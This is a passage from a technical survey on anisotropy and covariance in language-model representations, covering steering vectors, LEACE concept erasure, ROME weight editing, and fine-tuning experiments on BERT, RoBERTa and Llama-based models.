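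How far this applies to transformers depends on which vectors are compared. Yao and colleagues show that attention gives the same result if an invertible matrix transforms the queries and its inverse transpose transforms the keys, so cosines between queries have no fixed meaning. This freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, where people usually steer. Normalization also restricts the residual stream, because each block divides the vector by its length, which an arbitrary stretch would change. A similar dispute concerns recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that training can leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined, which makes cosines arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replied that the ambiguity disappears if training constrains the vectors to unit length. The residual stream lies between these cases, so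 its ordinary cosines have some meaning, but there is no special reason to prefer them to other measures of similarity.

When $h$ becomes $Dh$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Dv$ and a readout $w$ becomes $D^{-\top}w$, as Yao and colleagues note, so the side effect $w^\top v$ is unchanged. The cosine between two steering vectors can change, and it doesn't measure interference. Suppose hidden states have the form $a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2$ with $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (1,1)$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.71, but the readout that recovers $a_2$ is $(0,1)$, and its inner product with $v_1$ is zero, so steering along $v_1$ doesn't change $a_2$. Higher cosines between steering vectors after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of side effects unless someone also measures the readouts.

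For the angle between directions to match their interference, the metric must come from the model's readouts. Park and colleagues proposed such a metric for the output layer, the causal inner product. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) computes it from the inverse covariance of the vocabulary's output vectors. Under this metric, concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that adding the vector for one concept should then leave the others unchanged. Whitening hidden states with their own covariance need not produce the same result.

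Whitening can also make the best direction for detecting a behaviour differ from the best direction for pushing towards it. Linear discriminant analysis finds the readout that best separates two classes relative to their spread, $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes. According to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), this readout is parallel to the difference of means, $m_+ - m_-$, only when that difference is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$. Otherwise their cosine is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. This bound is weak in an uneven space. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$ it is 0.001, and the cosine can be as low as 0.06.

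Suppose the variances are 100 and 1 and the class means differ by $(10,1)$. The detector is then $(0.1, 1)$, and its cosine similarity with the difference of means is 0.2. Adding it would move hidden states mostly along the second axis, although reaching the other class requires moving ten units along the first. But multiplying by $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ also suppresses estimation error on the dominant axis, by a factor of 1,000 in the worked example.

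The correction needs a reliable covariance, which is harder to estimate than a mean. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) notes that the sample whitening matrix is well defined when the dimension is far below the number of samples. With only 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. A large sample of unlabelled text can supply the overall covariance instead.

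### Why a steering vector is not unique

Two different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output. Adding a vector $v$ to the hidden state with a small strength $\alpha$ changes the output scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivative of each score with respect to each coordinate of the hidden state. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have approximately the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude from this that a steering vector cannot be uniquely identified from the model's behaviour (*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2026).

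The conclusion holds exactly only if a single such $v_0$ exists for all prompts, since $J$ differs between prompts. A vocabulary has far more entries than a hidden state has coordinates, so the dimensions of $J$ do not guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank of $J$ is often low in large models, which supports approximate rather than exact equivalence. They also estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations. But the model may be very sensitive to a direction in which hidden states vary little, so the covariance provides little information about $J$.

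Their experiments tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random unit vector orthogonal to $v$ changed the trait scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. This is weaker evidence for a null space than it seems, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions has almost no overlap with any particular readout. They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Non-identifiability could explain this small difference, but the difference would also be small if neither vector moved sentiment much.

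Even approximate equivalence makes some comparisons unreliable. A low cosine between the steering vectors of a base and a tuned model doesn't show that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the behaviour, because the difference may lie in directions that later layers ignore. Vectors that are equivalent for addition can also differ for ablation, which uses the same vector both to measure a component and to remove it. Let $v_0$ lie along the dominant axis and have no effect on the output. Adding $v + v_0$ then has the same effect as adding $v$, but ablating $v + v_0$ subtracts an amount that depends mostly on the activation's component along the dominant axis, which causes large random shifts along $v$. Yao and colleagues observe that Arditi and colleagues, in their work on a single "refusal direction", used one vector for both addition and ablation, as if the two were interchangeable.

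### Erasing a concept with the covariance taken into account

The remedy is to measure along one direction and subtract along another. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the best way to do this. The method, least-squares concept erasure, aims to leave no linear classifier able to predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. They proved that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean. An affine map with matrix $P$ achieves it if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the hidden states and the class labels. Many maps meet this condition, and the one with the smallest expected squared change is

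$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(h - \mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$$

Here $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula subtracts the mean, whitens, isolates the directions that correlate with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a concept with two classes and a full-rank covariance, it reduces to

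$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}, \qquad \delta = m_+ - m_-$$

Least-squares erasure uses the discriminant direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to measure how much of the concept is present, and removes that amount along $\delta$. Ordinary mean-centred ablation uses $\delta$ for both steps. It erases the concept equally well in the linear sense, but it can change the hidden states far more. With variances of 1,000 and 1 and a difference that points halfway between the two axes, ablation makes an expected squared change of about 500, against 2 for least-squares erasure. When the variance is the same in every direction, the two methods coincide. In an uneven space, ordinary ablation changes the hidden states more than erasure requires whenever the concept's direction leans even partly towards a dominant axis. In Belrose and colleagues' tests on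 language models, the covariance-aware version did less collateral damage than a method that ignores correlations.

The guarantee covers only group means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking examples when these means are equal. Nonlinear layers may also recover the concept from differences in covariance. Singh and colleagues note that erasing toxicity may leave a model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, which does not necessarily make it write harmless text.

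### Editing a fact with a borrowed covariance

The same separation improves weight edits. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of a feed-forward network as a store of facts. Its input on the last token of a subject's name is a key $k_*$, and its output is a value. To make the matrix return a new value $v_*$, ROME replaces $W$ by

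$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C \propto \mathbb{E}\,kk^\top$$

where $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Setting $C = I$ gives the simple rank-one edit from the background section. Among all edits that return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$, the version with the true $C$ changes the outputs for other inputs least in mean square.

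Including $C^{-1}$ can greatly reduce an edit's effect on other inputs. Suppose the inputs form the 4,096-dimensional cloud of offset plus even noise described earlier, with a random-pair cosine of about 0.9. The simple edit would give every other input about 90% of the change meant for $k_*$. With $C^{-1}$, the typical leak falls to $1/\sqrt{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$, or 1.6% (taking $C$ as an average rather than a sum). Because $C$ is uncentred, it corrects for the offset as well as the spread. However, these inputs are activations inside the feed-forward network, so measurements of anisotropy in the residual stream don't describe them.

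Now suppose someone estimates $C_0$ from a base model and edits a fine-tuned version whose inputs have covariance $C_1$. The edit still returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, because the denominator cancels for any positive definite $C$. A test of whether the edit took hold would therefore reveal nothing wrong. The mismatch appears only in the leak to other inputs. By Kantorovich's inequality, a standard bound on products of quadratic forms, the mean-square leak is at most

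$$\frac{(\kappa+1)^2}{4\kappa}$$

times the smallest possible leak. Here $\kappa$ compares directions. For each direction, take the factor by which fine-tuning multiplied the mean square of the inputs, and divide the largest factor by the smallest. If $\kappa = 2$, the leak grows by at most 12.5%, and if $\kappa = 4$, by at most 56%. If $\kappa = 100$, it can grow about 25-fold, although this worst case requires a key that lies partly along the most amplified direction and partly along the least amplified one. Fine-tuning that enlarges all the inputs equally has no effect. The danger comes from training that greatly strengthens one direction and leaves the rest alone.

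The same bound applies to least-squares erasure, with the centred covariance $\Sigma$ in place of $C$. If $\delta$ comes from the tuned model and $\Sigma$ from the base model, the erasure still equalises the class means, but it changes the hidden states more than necessary. An outdated $\delta$ is worse because the class means still differ after erasure, so a linear classifier can still detect the concept.

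Published editing work has not always estimated the covariance from the kind of text the model handles in use. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extends ROME to thousands of facts, estimates the covariance for GPT-J from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for edited facts, reused the released statistics for GPT-J but computed new ones for Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned on conversations, instead of borrowing them from its base model. The new statistics also came from Wikipedia, however, and a chat model's inputs during a conversation may be distributed differently.

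The closest evidence on how a covariance mismatch affects edits comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that edits carried over to paraphrases 2.6 percentage points more often when the covariance was estimated on partly masked text, which the model sees during generation, instead of on clean text. This comparison changed the text rather than the model's weights, and the gain was in generalisation, not specificity.

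Even a well-matched covariance may cause problems. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that the covariance term distorts edits when someone changes several facts about one subject, and that the edits then fail on reworded prompts. This could happen because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the edit respond mainly to directions in which ordinary inputs have small components and $k_*$ stands out. If rewording a prompt shifts the key along those directions, the edited matrix responds more weakly to the same subject. The more uneven the inputs are, the more the edit depends on those directions.

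## Measurements and training experiments on text encoders

The earliest measurements of how fine-tuning changes anisotropy come from text encoders, which are transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa that convert text into vectors but don't generate text. People usually fine-tune an encoder on one labelled task, such as judging whether a review is positive. To get a single vector for a text, they average the hidden states of its tokens or take the hidden state of the classification token, a marker at the start of every input.

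### BERT and RoBERTa tuned on sentence similarity

Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. The model averages the hidden states of each sentence, and training moves the cosine between the two averages towards the rating. They measured isotropy with the partition score from the background section, on which 1 means isotropic, and performance as the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings. They then altered the hidden states in four ways and measured both again after each. One alteration subtracted the mean, and another also removed the 12 dominant directions. The other two sorted the hidden states into 27 clusters and applied the same two alterations within each cluster. Each cell of the table gives the correlation (times 100) and then the isotropy score.

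| Alteration | BERT, pretrained | BERT, tuned | RoBERTa, pretrained | RoBERTa, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 / 0.000011 | 84.4 / 0.0041 | 34.0 / 0.0000025 | 81.1 / 0.00033 |
| Subtract mean | 59.7 / 0.00011 | 84.9 / 0.0066 | 37.7 / 0.083 | 81.3 / 0.0061 |
| Subtract mean, remove top 12 directions | 69.2 / 0.59 | 82.1 / 0.22 | 66.0 / 0.86 | 79.7 / 0.18 |
| Subtract cluster means | 67.7 / 0.31 | 80.1 / 0.11 | 60.3 / 0.69 | 76.0 / 0.05 |
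| Subtract cluster means, remove top 12 directions per cluster | 74.0 / 0.83 | 64.4 / 0.60 | 73.9 / 0.95 | 61.0 / 0.28 |

In the unaltered hidden states, tuning raised the isotropy score about 370-fold in BERT and 130-fold in RoBERTa, but both models stayed far from isotropic. Most of the increase was in the upper layers, and the classification token was more anisotropic than the other tokens in most layers. The training objective explains at least part of the rise. It pushes the cosine between unrelated sentences toward zero, which is impossible to reach while all sentence vectors share a large offset, so the loss directly penalizes that offset. Consistent with this, subtracting the mean improved the pretrained models by 4 to 6 points and the tuned models by less than one.

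With the mean removed, BERT's score still rose with tuning, from 0.00011 to 0.0066, but RoBERTa's fell from 0.083 to 0.0061. When the 12 dominant directions were also removed, both tuned models scored lower than their pretrained versions. Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded that tuning greatly increases the number of elongated directions.

A short calculation shows what these numbers can mean. For a centred Gaussian cloud, the partition function along an axis with variance $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda_i/2}$, so the score is about

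$$I \approx e^{-(\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)/2}$$

The centred score depends on the absolute gap between the largest and smallest variances, not on their ratio. Assuming the smallest variance is near zero, the scores imply that fine-tuning lowered BERT's largest variance from about 18 to 10 and raised RoBERTa's from about 5 to 10. The scores after removing 12 directions give the thirteenth-largest variance, which rose from about 1.1 to 3.0 in BERT and from 0.3 to 3.4 in RoBERTa. In both models, the largest variance went from roughly 17 times the thirteenth to about 3 times. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, so these figures are rough. They are consistent with more directions becoming strongly elongated, but they also suggest that variance became more even among the leading directions. The effective rank could therefore have risen even in RoBERTa, where the centred score fell.

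The alterations also test how the models use their dominant directions. Compared with subtracting the mean alone, removing the top 12 directions raised the correlation by 9.5 points in pretrained BERT and 28 points in pretrained RoBERTa, but lowered it by 2.8 points in tuned BERT and 1.6 in tuned RoBERTa. Removing the 700 weakest of the 768 directions left the tuned models with correlations of 82.9 and 78.6, so the 68 strongest directions are nearly enough for the task. The tuned models also kept nearly all their performance without the top 12, so Rajaee and Pilehvar went a little too far in inferring that the dominant directions carry the essential knowledge after tuning. In RoBERTa, removing those 12 did less harm than removing the 700 weakest. The task information seems to be spread redundantly across a few dozen strong directions.

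Fine-tuning also broke up the local structure. In the pretrained models, hidden states clustered partly by word frequency, so removing each cluster's mean and dominant directions improved the similarity judgements. After fine-tuning, the frequency clusters had faded, and the same treatment cut BERT's correlation from 84.4 to 64.4, well below the pretrained model's correlation after treatment. Partly for this reason, Bernas and colleagues argue for studying local geometry as well as global covariance.

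### Classification stretches the space along class boundaries

Training a classifier tends to lower isotropy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection*, trained BERT to classify the intent behind short user requests in six domains, then measured the isotropy of its classification-token representations on three datasets with other intents. The partition score, computed after centring, fell from about 0.96 to about 0.71 on all three.

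This support for the hypothesis is weaker than it appears because, by the approximation above, multiplying BERT's original vectors by 2.9 would lower the score from 0.96 to 0.71 without changing the shape of the cloud. The centred score for pretrained BERT was 0.96 here but 0.00011 in Rajaee and Pilehvar's study. Different tokens, texts or scaling could explain the gap, but it means that the absolute values can't be compared across studies.

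A measure without this problem shows the same tendency. In *Shrink the longest*, Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether one sentence paraphrases another and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They tracked the largest squared singular value as a share of the sum of all squared singular values. This share doesn't change when every vector doubles in length, and it rose during training. By the end, a single direction accounted for between 66% and 83% of the variance in the last layer's centred classification-token states. They attribute this concentration partly to a new direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

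That explanation fits the arithmetic. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their means lie a distance $D$ apart, and the variance within each class adds up to $T$ over all directions. If little of $T$ lies along the line between the means, that line holds a share of about

$$\frac{D^2/4}{D^2/4 + T}$$

of the total variance. A share of 73%, the value for BERT on paraphrases, needs a $D$ of only about $3.3\sqrt{T}$. The classification loss keeps falling as the classes move apart, so training has a reason to stretch this direction. With $K$ classes, the class means can differ along at most $K-1$ directions, so two-class tasks should concentrate the variance most.

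Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh formalize this conflict in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024). They show that the requirements for a high IsoScore conflict with both compact, well-separated clusters and the objective of a linear classifier. The increase in anisotropy is therefore close to a by-product of doing the task well, at least in the layer that feeds the classifier.

### Contrastive training mostly does the opposite

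Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts dissimilar ones. Its usual loss for text $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

where $h_i^+$ is the vector of a matching text and $\tau$ is a small constant called the temperature. In the supervised form, people or existing datasets supply the matches, for instance a question and its answer. In the unsupervised form, the encoder processes the same text twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the two results count as a match.

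The denominator pushes all texts apart. Scale the vectors to unit length, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the resulting cloud. Averaged over many texts and expanded to second order, the logarithm of the mean exponential in the denominator is

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\tau} + \frac{\mu^\top \Sigma \mu + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The first term is the random-pair cosine divided by $\tau$, so this training minimises the most common measure of anisotropy. The term $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed total variance, it is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, so the loss also favours spreading variance evenly across directions. In *SimCSE* (2021), which introduced the unsupervised method, Gao, Yao and Chen gave a related argument that contrastive training flattens the singular values of sentence vectors, and they confirmed the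 effect empirically.

Later measurements mostly agree. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found an IsoScore of 0.161 for a BERT-large model with unsupervised contrastive training, compared with 0.097 for the untuned model with averaged tokens and 0.019 with the classification token. The higher score is evidence that training spread the embeddings more evenly rather than only reducing their offset. An economic history paper, *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), applied the same kind of training to a BERT model of historical English. The average cosine between nearest neighbours fell from 0.974 to 0.655. Nearest neighbours are similar by definition, so this drop is weaker evidence about the whole cloud than a drop between random pairs would be.

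The most detailed recent test is in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026). They tuned an encoder on synonyms, dictionary definitions and hard negatives, which are wrong definitions made to look right, for example by inserting "not". The random-pair cosine fell from 0.126 to 0.012, which suggests that training nearly eliminated the offset. The effective rank, computed from singular values, barely changed (247.0 to 247.2), indicating that the number of directions in use stayed about the same. Mohr and colleagues describe this as recalibrating the space without expanding it.

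However, the constant rank depends on how they formed the text vectors. Those figures come from averaging the tokens of the last layer. A weighted average over the last four layers gave these results:

| Weighted average of the last four layers | Random-pair cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.303 | 177.0 |
| Tuned without hard negatives | 0.166 | 193.9 |
| Tuned with hard negatives | 0.015 | 239.4 |

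Here tuning raised the effective rank by a third, and hard negatives caused most of the change in both measures. The tuned versions also learned the layer weights, which could explain part of their difference from the untuned model but not the effect of hard negatives. Mohr and colleagues trained each version only once. Their starting model had already been trained contrastively on about a billion sentence pairs, so an encoder that had only been pretrained might change differently.

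The tuned encoder's vectors were more isotropic, but it didn't improve on every task. It found the right definition among its top ten results 65% of the time, up from 55%, and learned to tell definitions from their negations. But it got worse at matching paraphrased noun phrases, and its success rate there fell from 70% to 66%.

Contrastive training can also increase anisotropy. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, studied Llama models that other researchers had converted into encoders. The first step of the conversion lets each token attend to later tokens and trains the model to fill in masked words, and the second adds contrastive training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first step raised the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in every layer. Adding unsupervised contrastive training lowered it, but adding supervised contrastive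 training instead raised it to the highest level of any version. The supervised version still generally did best at predicting properties of words, such as whether a noun is animate.

Feng and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It may arise partly because the loss acts on whole-sentence vectors, so it constrains individual words only through their combination. That can't be the full explanation, because averaging word vectors preserves any offset they all share, and the loss should then reduce it. A mismatch between the training texts and the test sentences could also be responsible. The result does show that knowing a loss is contrastive isn't enough to predict the sign of its effect.

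### Why the results differ in sign

The studies differ in objective, measure, layer and token all at once. Comparisons within a single study keep most other things the same, so they show how much each choice matters.

Different measures of the same hidden states can give opposite results. In Rajaee and Pilehvar's RoBERTa, fine-tuning made the raw score 130 times higher and the centred score 14 times lower. This would happen if the offset shrank while the largest variance grew.

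The choice of token matters nearly as much. In Tsukagoshi and Sasano's measurements, contrastive training multiplied BERT-large's IsoScore by 8.7 relative to a baseline that uses the classification token, and by 1.7 relative to one that averages over tokens. Studies of classifiers usually measure the classification token in the last layer, where the training signal enters the network and where the task's effect is likely to be strongest.

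Tuning can also shift different layers in opposite directions. Before tuning, the random-pair cosine in Mohr and colleagues' encoder was between 0.45 and 0.50 in layers 5 to 11 and 0.146 in layer 12. Tuning lowered it in the last layer but raised it in the earlier ones. The headline figures describe only the final output, so they would mislead anyone editing a middle layer of that model.

The objective still has an effect when these choices are held fixed. Losses that compare cosines penalise a common offset, and classification losses reward variance along a few class directions. Variance can also concentrate in a few directions without any change to the encoder's weights. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found tenfold lower IsoScores for classification instructions. For encoders, the first half of the hypothesis therefore holds mainly for the spread near the output of a classifier, and it fails for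 the offset under similarity training and most contrastive training.

### Experiments that change isotropy during training

The measurements so far can't show whether anisotropy helps or harms a model, because training changes many things at once. A regulariser, an extra term in the loss, can raise or lower isotropy while the model learns the same task.

Zhang and colleagues tried two regularisers on their intent classifier: the unsupervised contrastive loss, and a penalty on the difference between the correlation matrix of the coordinates and the identity matrix, which discourages coordinates from varying together. To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on two examples of each of five new intents, repeating this for 500 random selections. On banking requests, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.5% with the contrastive loss, 83.9% with the correlation penalty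 and 85.2% with both. RoBERTa gained more, rising from 81.4% to 88.0% with both. On another dataset, which had 64 intents, BERT gained less than one point.

The partition scores also rose, from about 0.72 to between 0.75 and 0.80, but accuracy was highest at a moderate level of isotropy and fell when isotropy increased further. When Zhang and colleagues applied contrastive training after the classifier training instead of during it, isotropy rose and accuracy fell on both datasets they tried. Higher isotropy alone therefore can't explain the improved results. The regularisers may have helped by preserving distinctions that the new intents needed but the training intents didn't.

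Kudrjashov and colleagues used a regulariser that acts within each class, so that it doesn't pull the classes together. It connects the vectors of one class in a batch into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links them all. It then selects the edges that reflect real structure and rewards the model for making their lengths equal. For RoBERTa on paraphrases, the share of centred variance along the leading direction fell from 83% to 61%. Task scores changed little, by between −0.003 and +0.013 across the four combinations of model and task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Similarly, *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier test, from 2022, in which several isotropy regularisers gave no consistent improvement in the task scores of BERT-like models.

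*REZE* (2026) shows that embeddings can become more isotropic while staying close to their pretrained geometry. It adds a regulariser to contrastive training that limits how far the training tasks can shift the embeddings. With this regulariser, IsoScore was more than double that of the standard method on chemistry texts and more than triple on code and finance texts.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023). They wanted to control IsoScore itself, but ran into a sampling problem. When a batch has fewer vectors than dimensions, its covariance matrix looks uneven when the true one is even. For $n$ samples from an isotropic Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the estimated effective number of directions is about $nd/(n+d)$. With 700 samples in 768 dimensions, this gives 366, or an IsoScore of about 0.48 instead of 1. Comparisons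 of a base model with a tuned one should therefore use samples of equal size, preferably much larger than the number of dimensions.

Their solution blends each batch's covariance with one estimated from 250,000 token vectors, and updates that estimate after every pass through the data. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

where $\text{IsoScore}^\star$ is the stabilised score over the token vectors of all layers. A positive $\lambda$ makes the space more isotropic and a negative one less. They tuned BERT, ALBERT (a smaller BERT variant that shares weights between layers) and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) on nine tasks, with five random seeds each.

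The best value of $\lambda$ was negative, which lowers isotropy, in all 27 combinations of model and task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, lowering isotropy improved 21 results, left one unchanged and worsened five. The gains were small, averaging about 0.35 points and never exceeding 1.3. Part of the improvement may come from hyperparameter search, because Rudman and Eickhoff chose the best of 24 settings for their regulariser, while ordinary fine-tuning had no comparable search. The consistently negative $\lambda$ is harder to explain this way, because they also tried positive values and performance tended to fall as isotropy rose.

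They also tested the older cosine-similarity penalty used to encourage isotropy. It moved the mean of the hidden states towards zero, as expected from the formula for the random-pair cosine, but left their spread extremely uneven. The last-layer scores of 0.004 to 0.007 correspond to only about four to six effective directions out of 768. The penalty usually lowered performance slightly, and in ALBERT it lowered scores on two tasks by about five points. Earlier claims about the benefits of isotropy that rest on such penalties are therefore mostly about the mean's distance from zero.

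Zhang and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with Rudman and Eickhoff's. Zhang and colleagues tested new labels, which require directions that the original labels didn't use, while Rudman and Eickhoff tested the same task they trained on, where a few class directions are enough. Their regulariser also acted mainly on the early layers, and the later layers stayed highly anisotropic even when $\lambda$ was positive. They note that fine-tuning gives a model little time to adapt, so their results don't show whether a model trained to be isotropic from the start would perform worse.

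### Single coordinates that carry the task

In pretrained models, outlier dimensions often dominate cosine similarity but have little effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning can change this. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned four encoders and four small text-generating models on five two-class tasks. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average.

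| Model | Outliers before | Outliers after | Largest variance before | Largest variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619 | 3,512 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.7 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.2 | 6.5 |

The counts after tuning combine all tasks and random seeds, so a single tuned BERT need not have 62 outliers. The largest variance grew about 50-fold in BERT and about 670-fold in RoBERTa. It fell in the two larger Pythia models, so tuning does not always increase it, even for one kind of task. In GPT-2, the three largest outliers were the same before and after tuning.

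Rudman and colleagues then tried to do each task using only the coordinate with the highest variance, assigning the label according to whether its value exceeded a threshold. In GPT-2 this reached 79.7% accuracy on average, compared with 81.9% for the full model. In BERT it reached only 69.4%, compared with 83.6%, but other coordinates did much better. On the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, BERT's fifth-largest outlier coordinate alone came within 0.6% of the full model's accuracy.

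Across most models and tasks, coordinates with higher variance predicted the label better. We would expect this if fine-tuning stretches the cloud of representations along the line between the classes, because any coordinate that contributes strongly to that line gains both variance and information about the label. For some models, the correlation was weak or absent on two of the tasks. On one of those tasks, the small Pythia models hardly beat guessing the more common answer.

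### What task accuracy can show about editing

None of these experiments added a steering vector to a fixed model and measured what else changed. The regularisation experiments are the least informative about editing, because the whole model adapts to the new geometry while it trains. A classifier that works well in an uneven space may still perform badly when someone pushes its hidden states in an unfamiliar direction. Rajaee and Pilehvar did edit a trained model by removing dominant directions, and they showed that the same edit can help before tuning and hurt after it. But they measured only performance on the similarity task, so they tested the edit's effect on the trained behaviour and not its specificity.

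The intent study is closer to the statistical problem of steering. Learning to distinguish intents from two examples each is much like estimating a difference of means from two examples, and an unrelated dominant direction can cause errors in both. Zhang and colleagues also tested whitening. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, before and after intent training.

| Dataset and examples per intent | BERT | BERT, whitened | Tuned BERT | Tuned BERT, whitened |
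|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 2 | 57.1 | 73.0 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| Banking, 10 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| 64 intents, 2 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 64 intents, 10 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 94.4 |

In untuned BERT, whitening added 11 to 16 points with two examples and 3 to 5 points with ten. This drop is consistent with an estimation error that falls mostly on dominant directions and shrinks with more examples, although a classifier's sensitivity to the scale of its inputs might explain some of the gain. After intent training, whitening helped in one case and had no effect or was slightly harmful in the others. The tuned model was less isotropic by the partition score, yet the classifier learned far more from two examples than it did with the untuned model. So for concepts related to the training task, greater anisotropy went with better estimates, contrary to the hypothesis.

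This may be because measures of anisotropy use the total covariance, whereas the error in a difference of means depends on the covariance within each class. Moving two classes apart raises the total variance without changing the variance within each class. A steering vector for the trained distinction can therefore become more accurate while every measure of spread gets worse.

The prediction reverses for an unrelated concept. Suppose someone estimates a steering vector for politeness in one of Kudrjashov and colleagues' two-class models, using polite and impolite texts whose paraphrase or grammar labels are random. Differences between the classes then add variance within both the polite and impolite groups. Since the estimation error follows that variance, between 66% and 83% of its expected squared length would lie along the class direction, which the classifier uses. Whether this changes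 the classifier's answers depends on the size of the error relative to the gap between the classes. Pairing polite and impolite texts that have the same label would remove most of this error.

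## Measurements on generative models during instruction, preference and reward training

People mostly steer generative models, which usually go through supervised fine-tuning, then a preference method such as DPO, then reinforcement learning. If the training objective determines how the geometry changes, as it does in encoders, a single model's geometry could change in different directions at different stages. Li and colleagues followed one model through all three stages and found that its geometry did change in different directions.

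### Effective rank from pretraining to reward training

They computed the centred effective rank and the power-law exponent from the last-layer hidden states of the final token in each of many text sequences. For the pretraining runs, they used 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text.

They call the three phases of pretraining warmup (the early collapse in effective rank), entropy-seeking (the expansion) and compression-seeking (the later contraction). During the collapse, the models produced repetitive text. During the expansion, their predictions came to match the statistics of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on factual questions came during the contraction. Across pretraining checkpoints, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62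 and −0.89 depending on the model. This is evidence against treating a fall in effective rank as damage, but it doesn't show that contraction improves accuracy, because both quantities change as training goes on.

The post-training measurements used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank of its representations rose steadily through SFT, rose again through DPO, and fell steadily through RLVR. This contradicts the general claim that fine-tuning makes representations more anisotropic. Of the three standard stages, only RLVR had that effect, while SFT and DPO made the spread more even.

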